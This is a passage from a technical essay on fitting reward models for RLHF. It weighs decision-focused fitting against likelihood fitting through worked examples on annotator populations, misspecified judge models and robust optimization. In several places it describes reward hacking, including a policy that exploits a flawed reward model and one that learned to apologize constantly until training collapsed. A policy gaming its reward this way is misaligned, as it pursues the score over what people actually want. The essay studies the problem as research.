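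If she instead keeps the old comparisons and adds an equal number each round, θ goes from 0.82 to −0.63, −0.10, 0.15 and 0.09, and eventually settles near 0.12. The average true reward is then 0.48, compared with −4.92 after the first fit and 0.52 for the best θ. The reward model still wrongly ranks c first, but the new comparisons have brought its scores so close together that the penalty keeps the policy near the starting model.

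Gao and colleagues used their fitted formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of refitting the reward model in k rounds. They assumed that the formula's constants stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up. Under these assumptions, k rounds would multiply the highest attainable gold reward by k, though they say this must stop holding beyond some number of rounds.

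New judgments are expensive, so several newer methods avoid them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) corrects the reward model for the change in the policy's responses without new samples or labels. One way to do this is to give more weight to recorded comparisons whose responses resemble the policy's current ones. In the example, the recorded comparisons of b with c would then count for more, and the first correction would require no new judgments. But weighting can't help if the recorded data include no comparisons with c.

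*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) compares a reward model that keeps adapting to the policy's latest responses during PPO with one that stays fixed. The comparison is fairly direct because both versions start from the same reward model, trained on the same preferences. Measured by a separate "true" reward, adaptation made training faster and did better on a test set. This is evidence for adapting the reward model to the policy, though the method still does not choose the reward model for the value of the policy it produces.

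Two other methods also update the reward model along with the policy. *Cooper* (2025) reports less reward hacking, but it relies on rules that check whether an answer is correct, so it can measure true value only on tasks with checkable answers. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) aims more generally to use each model to improve the other as the policy's responses change.

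*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to score apologies highly. The policy began to apologize constantly, and training collapsed. The proposed remedy gives the reward model access to the policy's internal states, which differ between responses that exploit the reward and those that do not. These states may show that something has changed, but they contain no new information about what people want.

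### Choosing the reward by its outcome

A method can draw comparisons from the current policy and still optimize the wrong objective. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) considers a reward fitted by likelihood to comparisons between responses from the policy that the reward itself produces. The substitution behind DPO reduces this two-level problem to a single search over policies. One part of the resulting gradient improves the predictions for the current responses. The other makes responses less likely if their comparisons are hard to predict, but a response whose comparisons are easy to predict isn't necessarily good.

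IEO would require the developer to train a policy for each candidate reward and keep the reward whose policy does best. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) does this on a small scale. An inner loop trains a policy on a reward that combines several components with weights w. An outer loop scores the policy on validation prompts and uses the score to choose the next w. The validation score is an average reward, so the method can correct the weights but not an error in the score. Its baseline is RLHF with the original reward, so the comparison doesn't show whether choosing a reward model's own parameters this way would beat fitting them by maximum likelihood to the same comparison data.

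It is also possible to leave the reward model alone and change the policy's objective. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat RLHF as a decision under a misspecified objective. They consider every reward within a distance δ of the learned one and choose the policy whose largest regret over these rewards is smallest. If s_i is the score of response i and π_i its probability, the largest regret is

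δ + max over i of (s_i − δπ_i) − Σ π_i s_i,

when δ limits the sum of the absolute errors in the scores. A high-scoring response with little probability makes this large, so the policy spreads its probability over several good-looking responses. In their experiments, the highest gold reward on held-out prompts was 1.43, compared with 1.20 for PPO and 1.27 for GRPO, another common method. Guarding against the lowest reward instead of the largest regret gave only 0.79.

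For the three responses with θ = 0.82 and δ = 5, this rule assigns probabilities of 17%, 33% and 50% to a, b and c. Average true reward rises from −5 to −2.2, and a very large δ would raise it to −1.3 by making the three equally likely. Hedging limits the damage from a bad reward model, but the rule never uses the comparisons showing that c is the worst response.

A direct test of the argument for IEO would fit the same reward class to the same human comparisons twice, once by likelihood and once by the estimated value of the resulting policy. New judges would then compare the two policies. Each of the experiments above does part of this. They keep the labels fixed while changing where the reward model has to be accurate, choose a few weights based on outcomes, or hedge against errors in a reward already fitted by likelihood.

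## The case for better estimation and better feedback

The main objection to IEO for reward models is that it needs the true value of each response, which nobody observes. Developers have only judgments, which they assume reflect that value. The direct test just described, in which new judges compare the finished policies, relies on the same assumption.

### Two populations with the same win rate

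In a made-up example, 60% of annotators value response A over response B by 4, and 40% value B over A by 10. Each annotator chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule, so the first group picks A 98.2% of the time and the second picks it about once in 22,000 comparisons. Overall, A wins

0.6 · 0.982 + 0.4 · 0.00005 = 58.9%

of comparisons, and the fitted reward favours A by ln(0.589/0.411) = 0.36. But the average value of A over B is

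0.6 · 4 − 0.4 · 10 = −1.6.

A policy that always gives A has a regret of 1.6. More comparisons would only make the estimate of 0.36 more precise, and a larger network would not help either, because 0.36 already fits the pooled comparisons perfectly.

IEO cannot detect the error. The mixed population chooses A 58.9% of the time, and so would a population in which everyone values A over B by 0.36. If the developer records only which response won, the two populations produce the same data. Any loss she computes from those data, including an estimate of the policy's value, will therefore lead her to the same response for both. If new judges from the mixed population compared a policy that gives A with one that gives B, they would prefer the one that gives A, which is worse, by 59% to 41%.

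The comparisons here do not contain the answer. In the previous section, the comparisons showed that c was the worst response, but the one-feature reward model could not represent this.

Without more information, the developer can only hedge by giving A with probability q. Her regret is then 1.6q in the mixed population and 0.36(1 − q) in the uniform one. At q = 0.18, her regret is 0.29 in both.

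### What other data would reveal

| Evidence | Mixed population | Uniform population |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate of A | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Same annotator, asked twice, gives the same answer | 98% | 52% |
| Average strength of preference for A | −1.6 | 0.36 |

Recording who made each judgment separates the two populations quickly. Asking a few dozen annotators twice each would be enough, as long as they don't just remember their first answer.

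But finding the two groups does not settle which response is better, because B has the higher average value only if the second group's gap is above 6. With a gap of 6, that group would choose A about once in 400 comparisons. To rule out a gap of 6 or less at the 5% level, the developer would need about 1,200 judgments from the group, all for B. If annotators pressed the wrong button 1% of the time, the second group's gap would appear to be 4.6 and the first group's 3.6, and A would seem better on average.

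Asking people how strongly they prefer a response is more direct, but it requires a common scale. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 10 means that a person almost always chooses the same response, which they may do without caring much about it. If each unit of the second group's gap mattered only half as much as the first group's, A would be better on average by 0.4. Choice data cannot determine how to weigh one person's preferences against another's, so the developer makes that moral judgment whenever she averages them.

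She can avoid it if she knows each user's group, because she can give everyone the response they prefer. The average value is then 2.4 higher than if everyone got B, and 4 higher than if everyone got A.

With more than two responses, even pooled comparisons can reveal a mixed population, because the log-odds may not add up. For example, if the judges who cared about accuracy and those who cared about tone both place a third response, C, exactly halfway between A and B, adding the log-odds of A beating C and C beating B predicts that A beats B 56.2% of the time. The actual rate is 58.9%. About 4,000 comparisons of each pair would be enough to detect this difference at two standard errors, but not to correct it, because three win rates cannot determine both the sizes of the groups and the values that each group gives to the responses.

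### When pooling does little harm

The example depends on a minority whose preferences are much stronger than the majority's. If individual gaps were spread symmetrically around their average, A would win more than half of the comparisons exactly when its average value was higher.

Pooling also works well when the gaps are small. Judges' answers then vary, which reveals more about how strongly they feel than if they always gave the same answer. Near zero, σ(t) is close to 1/2 + t/4, so averaging people's choices is almost the same as averaging their values. If the two groups' gaps were 0.4 and 1 instead of 4 and 10, A would win 46.7% of comparisons, and the fitted reward would favour B by 0.13, close to the true 0.16.

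With many responses, maximum likelihood chooses rewards that match each response's predicted number of wins to its actual number. If annotators compare every pair equally often, this means

Σⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ,

where pᵢⱼ is the share of comparisons that response i wins against response j. A higher reward goes with more predicted wins, so the fitted rewards rank responses by their average win rate. Voting theorists call this ranking the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that preference learning implicitly uses it when judgments depend on something the reward model cannot see, such as who the annotator is.

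The loss in average value can be large. Suppose everyone values responses on a scale from 0 to 1, and the log-odds of a choice are 10 times the difference in value. If 4.8% of people value B at 1 and A at 0, and the rest value A at 0.01 and B at 0, then each response wins half the comparisons, even though B's average value is five times A's. If the multiplier is k instead of 10, examples of this kind give ratios of about k/2. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang proved in 2025 that this is roughly the best worst-case ratio any method can achieve from comparisons alone, and that standard RLHF can do much worse.

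### How accurate must the model of the judge be?

So far, every annotator has followed the Bradley-Terry rule exactly. In practice, a developer can't learn people's values from their choices without assuming something about their rationality, for example that they usually choose what they value more. If people choose A 59% of the time, they may like A slightly and choose noisily, they may like B and tend to choose what they dislike, or they may have no preference and a habit of picking A. Collecting more choices would not distinguish these explanations. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. The second only reverses the sign of both the values and the way people choose, which adds little complexity, and the third needs no values at all.

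Such an assumption will never be exactly right, so it matters how quickly small errors in it grow. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for rewards inferred from people's actions, such as how they steer a vehicle.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's negative result covers continuous actions. For any finite set of recorded actions, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model, measured by KL divergence in every situation and for every possible reward. The recorded actions are also the ones this person is most likely to take. Yet the squared distance between the maximum likelihood estimate and the true reward parameters is more than half the largest possible within the class. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions recorded. For example, a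 driver might be very likely to turn the wheel by 12.31 degrees but not by 12.30 or 12.32, a case they consider unlikely in practice.

Their positive result assumes that the true parameters θ* are unique and that the log-probability of every action is strongly concave in the parameters, with curvature of at least c. The fitted parameters θ̃ then satisfy

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · KL,

where KL is the average divergence between the person's true choice probabilities and the assumed ones at θ*. With unlimited data, the argument is short:

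1. No model can have a higher expected log-likelihood than the true choice probabilities, so θ̃ can improve on θ* by at most KL.
2. Because of the curvature, θ̃ must improve on θ* by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖².

A small error in the model of the judge therefore causes only a small error in the reward, as long as c is not tiny. But c can be tiny for comparisons, where the curvature is σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)). This is 0.25 at a gap of 0 but only 0.00005 at a gap of 10. When people are almost certain of their choices, very different rewards predict nearly the same behaviour.

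In the two-population example, the model of the judge has a large error. At the true average of −1.6, the Bradley-Terry rule predicts that A wins 17% of comparisons, but A actually wins 59%. The divergence is 0.45, and the curvature between −1.6 and 0.36 is at least 0.14, so by the argument above, the squared error is at most 6.4. The actual squared error is 3.8.

Concavity can also fail in ordinary problems. It requires that once an action becomes less likely as a reward rises, it does not become more likely again as the reward rises further. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan give a simple navigation task that breaks this rule. In experiments on grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, however, they found that small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the reward, with either simulated biases or human data. They do not bound regret, because a new environment can magnify even a small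 error in the reward.

Some errors in the model of the judge are harmless. If annotators are twice as noisy as the developer assumes, all fitted differences shrink by half and the ranking stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which wrong models of behaviour still lead to a usable reward, and found that the standard models are not robust to a mistake about how much people discount the future.

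In simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), people's irrationality sometimes helped a learner infer their rewards when it knew how they were irrational. Wrongly assuming that they were noisily rational harmed its inferences far more than differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she cannot see a larger one further away, and a learner that makes this assumption concludes that she values the nearby reward almost as much as the larger one.

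These results are a reason to work on the model of the judge, but that model is hard to learn from behaviour alone. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan cite Shah and colleagues, who tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour across similar tasks and found it difficult without prior knowledge.

### A weak argument for the same conclusion

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper subtitled "Why the Gap Always Wins", claims a general limit on learning from biased feedback. Labels are misleading on a share α of prompts, where they favour the better of two responses with probability 1/2 + ε in one possible world and 1/2 − ε in another. The better response also differs between the two worlds. If γ is the value at stake on these prompts, then after n queries the largest expected regret is at least

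(γ/4) · exp(−nακ), where κ is about 8ε² for small ε.

This bound does not support the subtitle, because it approaches zero as n grows. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, it is 0.4% of γ after 1,000 queries and practically zero after 10,000.

The setup implies a stronger result. Suppose A is better in the first world, and labels favour it 60% of the time. In the second world B is better, but labels favour it only 40% of the time, so they still favour A 60% of the time. The labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so no number of queries can tell the worlds apart. When the two worlds reverse the rewards exactly, as in the simulation the paper describes, the largest regret is at least γ/2 for every n.

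The proposed remedy fails for the same reason. It uses an oracle to identify the misleading prompts so that the developer can collect more labels for them and follow the majority, but the majority favours A in both worlds. The developer would also need to know the direction of the bias or have some labels she can trust. The paper has no experimental results, only plans for simulations and placeholders for figures.

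### Richer rewards and weaker assumptions

A richer reward class can correct errors caused by limited capacity, but in the two-population example the reward must also take the annotator as an input. The developer then has to decide how to combine the annotators' rewards, whereas pooled training combines them without her noticing.

She can also stop assuming the logistic formula. Suppose annotators choose at random 20% of the time and otherwise follow the Bradley-Terry rule. A logistic fit then estimates a true gap of 4 as 2.05 and a gap of 1 as 0.78, so large gaps shrink more than small ones. This can change the decision when a policy must use one style for all prompts. If a detailed style is better by 4 on a quarter of prompts and a brief style is better by 1 on the rest, their advantages averaged over all prompts are 1.00 and 0.75, so the detailed style is better overall. The fitted rewards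 put these averages at 0.51 and 0.58, which favours the brief style.

Kallus proposed in 2025 to learn from preference data without specifying the link between rewards and choices. The approach is semiparametric because it restricts how responses affect the reward but not how rewards affect choices. In the example with the two styles, it could in principle recover the right trade-off, given enough comparisons across gaps of different sizes. It would not help the developer with two populations, because under any link where a higher reward means winning more than half the time, a response that wins 58.9% of comparisons must have the higher reward.

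### Robust optimization

The developer can hedge against errors in the reward instead of correcting them, as Wang and colleagues do with their distributionally robust method. They aim to protect the average reward over users, which is −1.6 in the two-population example.

Their regret guarantee applies only if that average is within δ of the learned reward, where δ is the largest error they allow for. Here δ must be at least 1.96, the distance from 0.36 to −1.6. With that value, the method gives A 59% of the time, and regret falls from 1.6 to 0.95. If the population were uniform, this caution would add 0.15 to regret.

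Wang and colleagues also prove that guarding against regret gives at least as much true reward as guarding against a low reward, provided the learned reward ranks the responses correctly. In the example the ranking is wrong, and guarding against a low reward does better. It splits the responses evenly, for a regret of 0.80. Regret-based training did much better in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but there the learned reward agreed with the "gold" reward on 85.7% of pairs.

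Choosing δ is harder. They suggest estimating it from the gap between the learned reward and a stronger reward model on a small set of prompts, and they also use the stronger model to tune the other settings. If the developer trained both models on pooled comparisons from the two populations, both would favour A by 0.36. The estimated error would then be near zero, so the method would provide almost no protection. The method is better suited to errors that the stronger model does not share. Even for those, the published evidence comes from a policy with only 0.5 billion parameters and uses a reward model in place of human judgments.

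### Applying preferences after training

Gans argues for "preference-free" training, which means fitting probabilities with a proper scoring rule, such as log-likelihood, and applying the user's costs only when she acts on those probabilities. The term does not exclude human judgments from training. The alternative he considers is to weight errors by their costs during training, which is not quite IEO because the weighted loss still scores probabilities rather than decisions.

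His main theorem concerns an outcome with two possible values. It assumes that training balances the benefit of sharper predictions against the difficulty of learning them, and that users receive calibrated probabilities. Preference-free training is then at least as good as training with weighted errors for every user who maximizes expected utility, provided that the weighting lowers the benefit of sharper predictions and the resulting predictors can be ranked by how informative they are.

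Suppose a preference-free model predicts 20% for half the cases and 80% for the other half. A false alarm has a loss of 7 and a missed case a loss of 3, so the user should act when the probability is above 70%. Her expected loss is 1.0 per case. If weighted training produces less informative predictions of 35% and 65%, she never acts and her expected loss is 1.5, and changing the cutoff cannot restore the lost information.

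Two of the conditions limit how far the theorem applies to IEO. The first, calibration, excludes models that cannot match the true probabilities, such as the linear models that Elliott and Lieli fitted to a cubic curve. The case for IEO is strongest with these models. The second is that weighting must weaken the incentive to learn. Gans shows that the usual class-weighted likelihood can violate this condition if either weight exceeds 1, and weighted training may then produce more informative predictions.

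He also gives a reason to build costs into training, which is that probabilities take effort to use. He cites a study in which radiologists often overrode confident, well-calibrated AI predictions with their own less accurate judgments. Building in the costs is better if the effort it saves outweighs the information it loses. A developer may be able to get the same benefit by keeping the accurate model and simplifying what users see.

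For language models, the theorem applies most directly to a scorer that estimates whether a response is acceptable. The developer can fit the scorer by likelihood and change the threshold for showing a response when her safety policy changes. Gans has a separate result for RLHF when users weigh qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness differently. Training that concentrates on the best response under one set of weights does worse than choosing a response after learning each user's weights. Part of this advantage is built in, because he assumes the later choice can search every possible response. In the two-population example, the advantage is the gain of 2.4 from giving each group its own favourite. To achieve it, the developer needs a reward for each group, which the pooled comparisons cannot provide.

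### Rewards that outlast one policy

An accurate reward model remains useful when the developer changes how she trains the policy, but a reward model chosen for the results it gives with one policy may not. In the three-response example, with a penalty of β = 0.1, the decision-aware choice is θ = 0.076, which gives an average true reward of 0.52. If the developer later lowers the penalty to 0.01 and keeps the same θ, the policy almost always gives c, and the average falls to −4.9. The correct rewards of 0, 1 and −5 would lead the policy to b under either penalty.

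This is a good argument for estimating the reward accurately, but a weaker one for fitting a wrong model by likelihood. The likelihood fit of θ = 0.82 also did well at β = 1 and failed at β = 0.1. If the developer has to keep the one-feature model, she can't safely reuse the reward she gets from either criterion.

Supporters of IEO can reply that she should refit the reward whenever the policy changes, just as the shop refits when its costs change. Refitting for the new penalty is easy in this example because θ = 0.0076 restores the old policy exactly. In practice, she would also need judgments on the new policy's responses and would have to repeat the work for every policy that uses the reward. Whether that is cheaper than building a better reward model depends on how often the policy changes and how much each judgment costs.

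Refitting as the policy changes can cover responses that people had not yet compared, but it cannot correct a mistake about what their judgments mean. A will win about 59% of the time however often the developer asks the mixed population to compare it with B.
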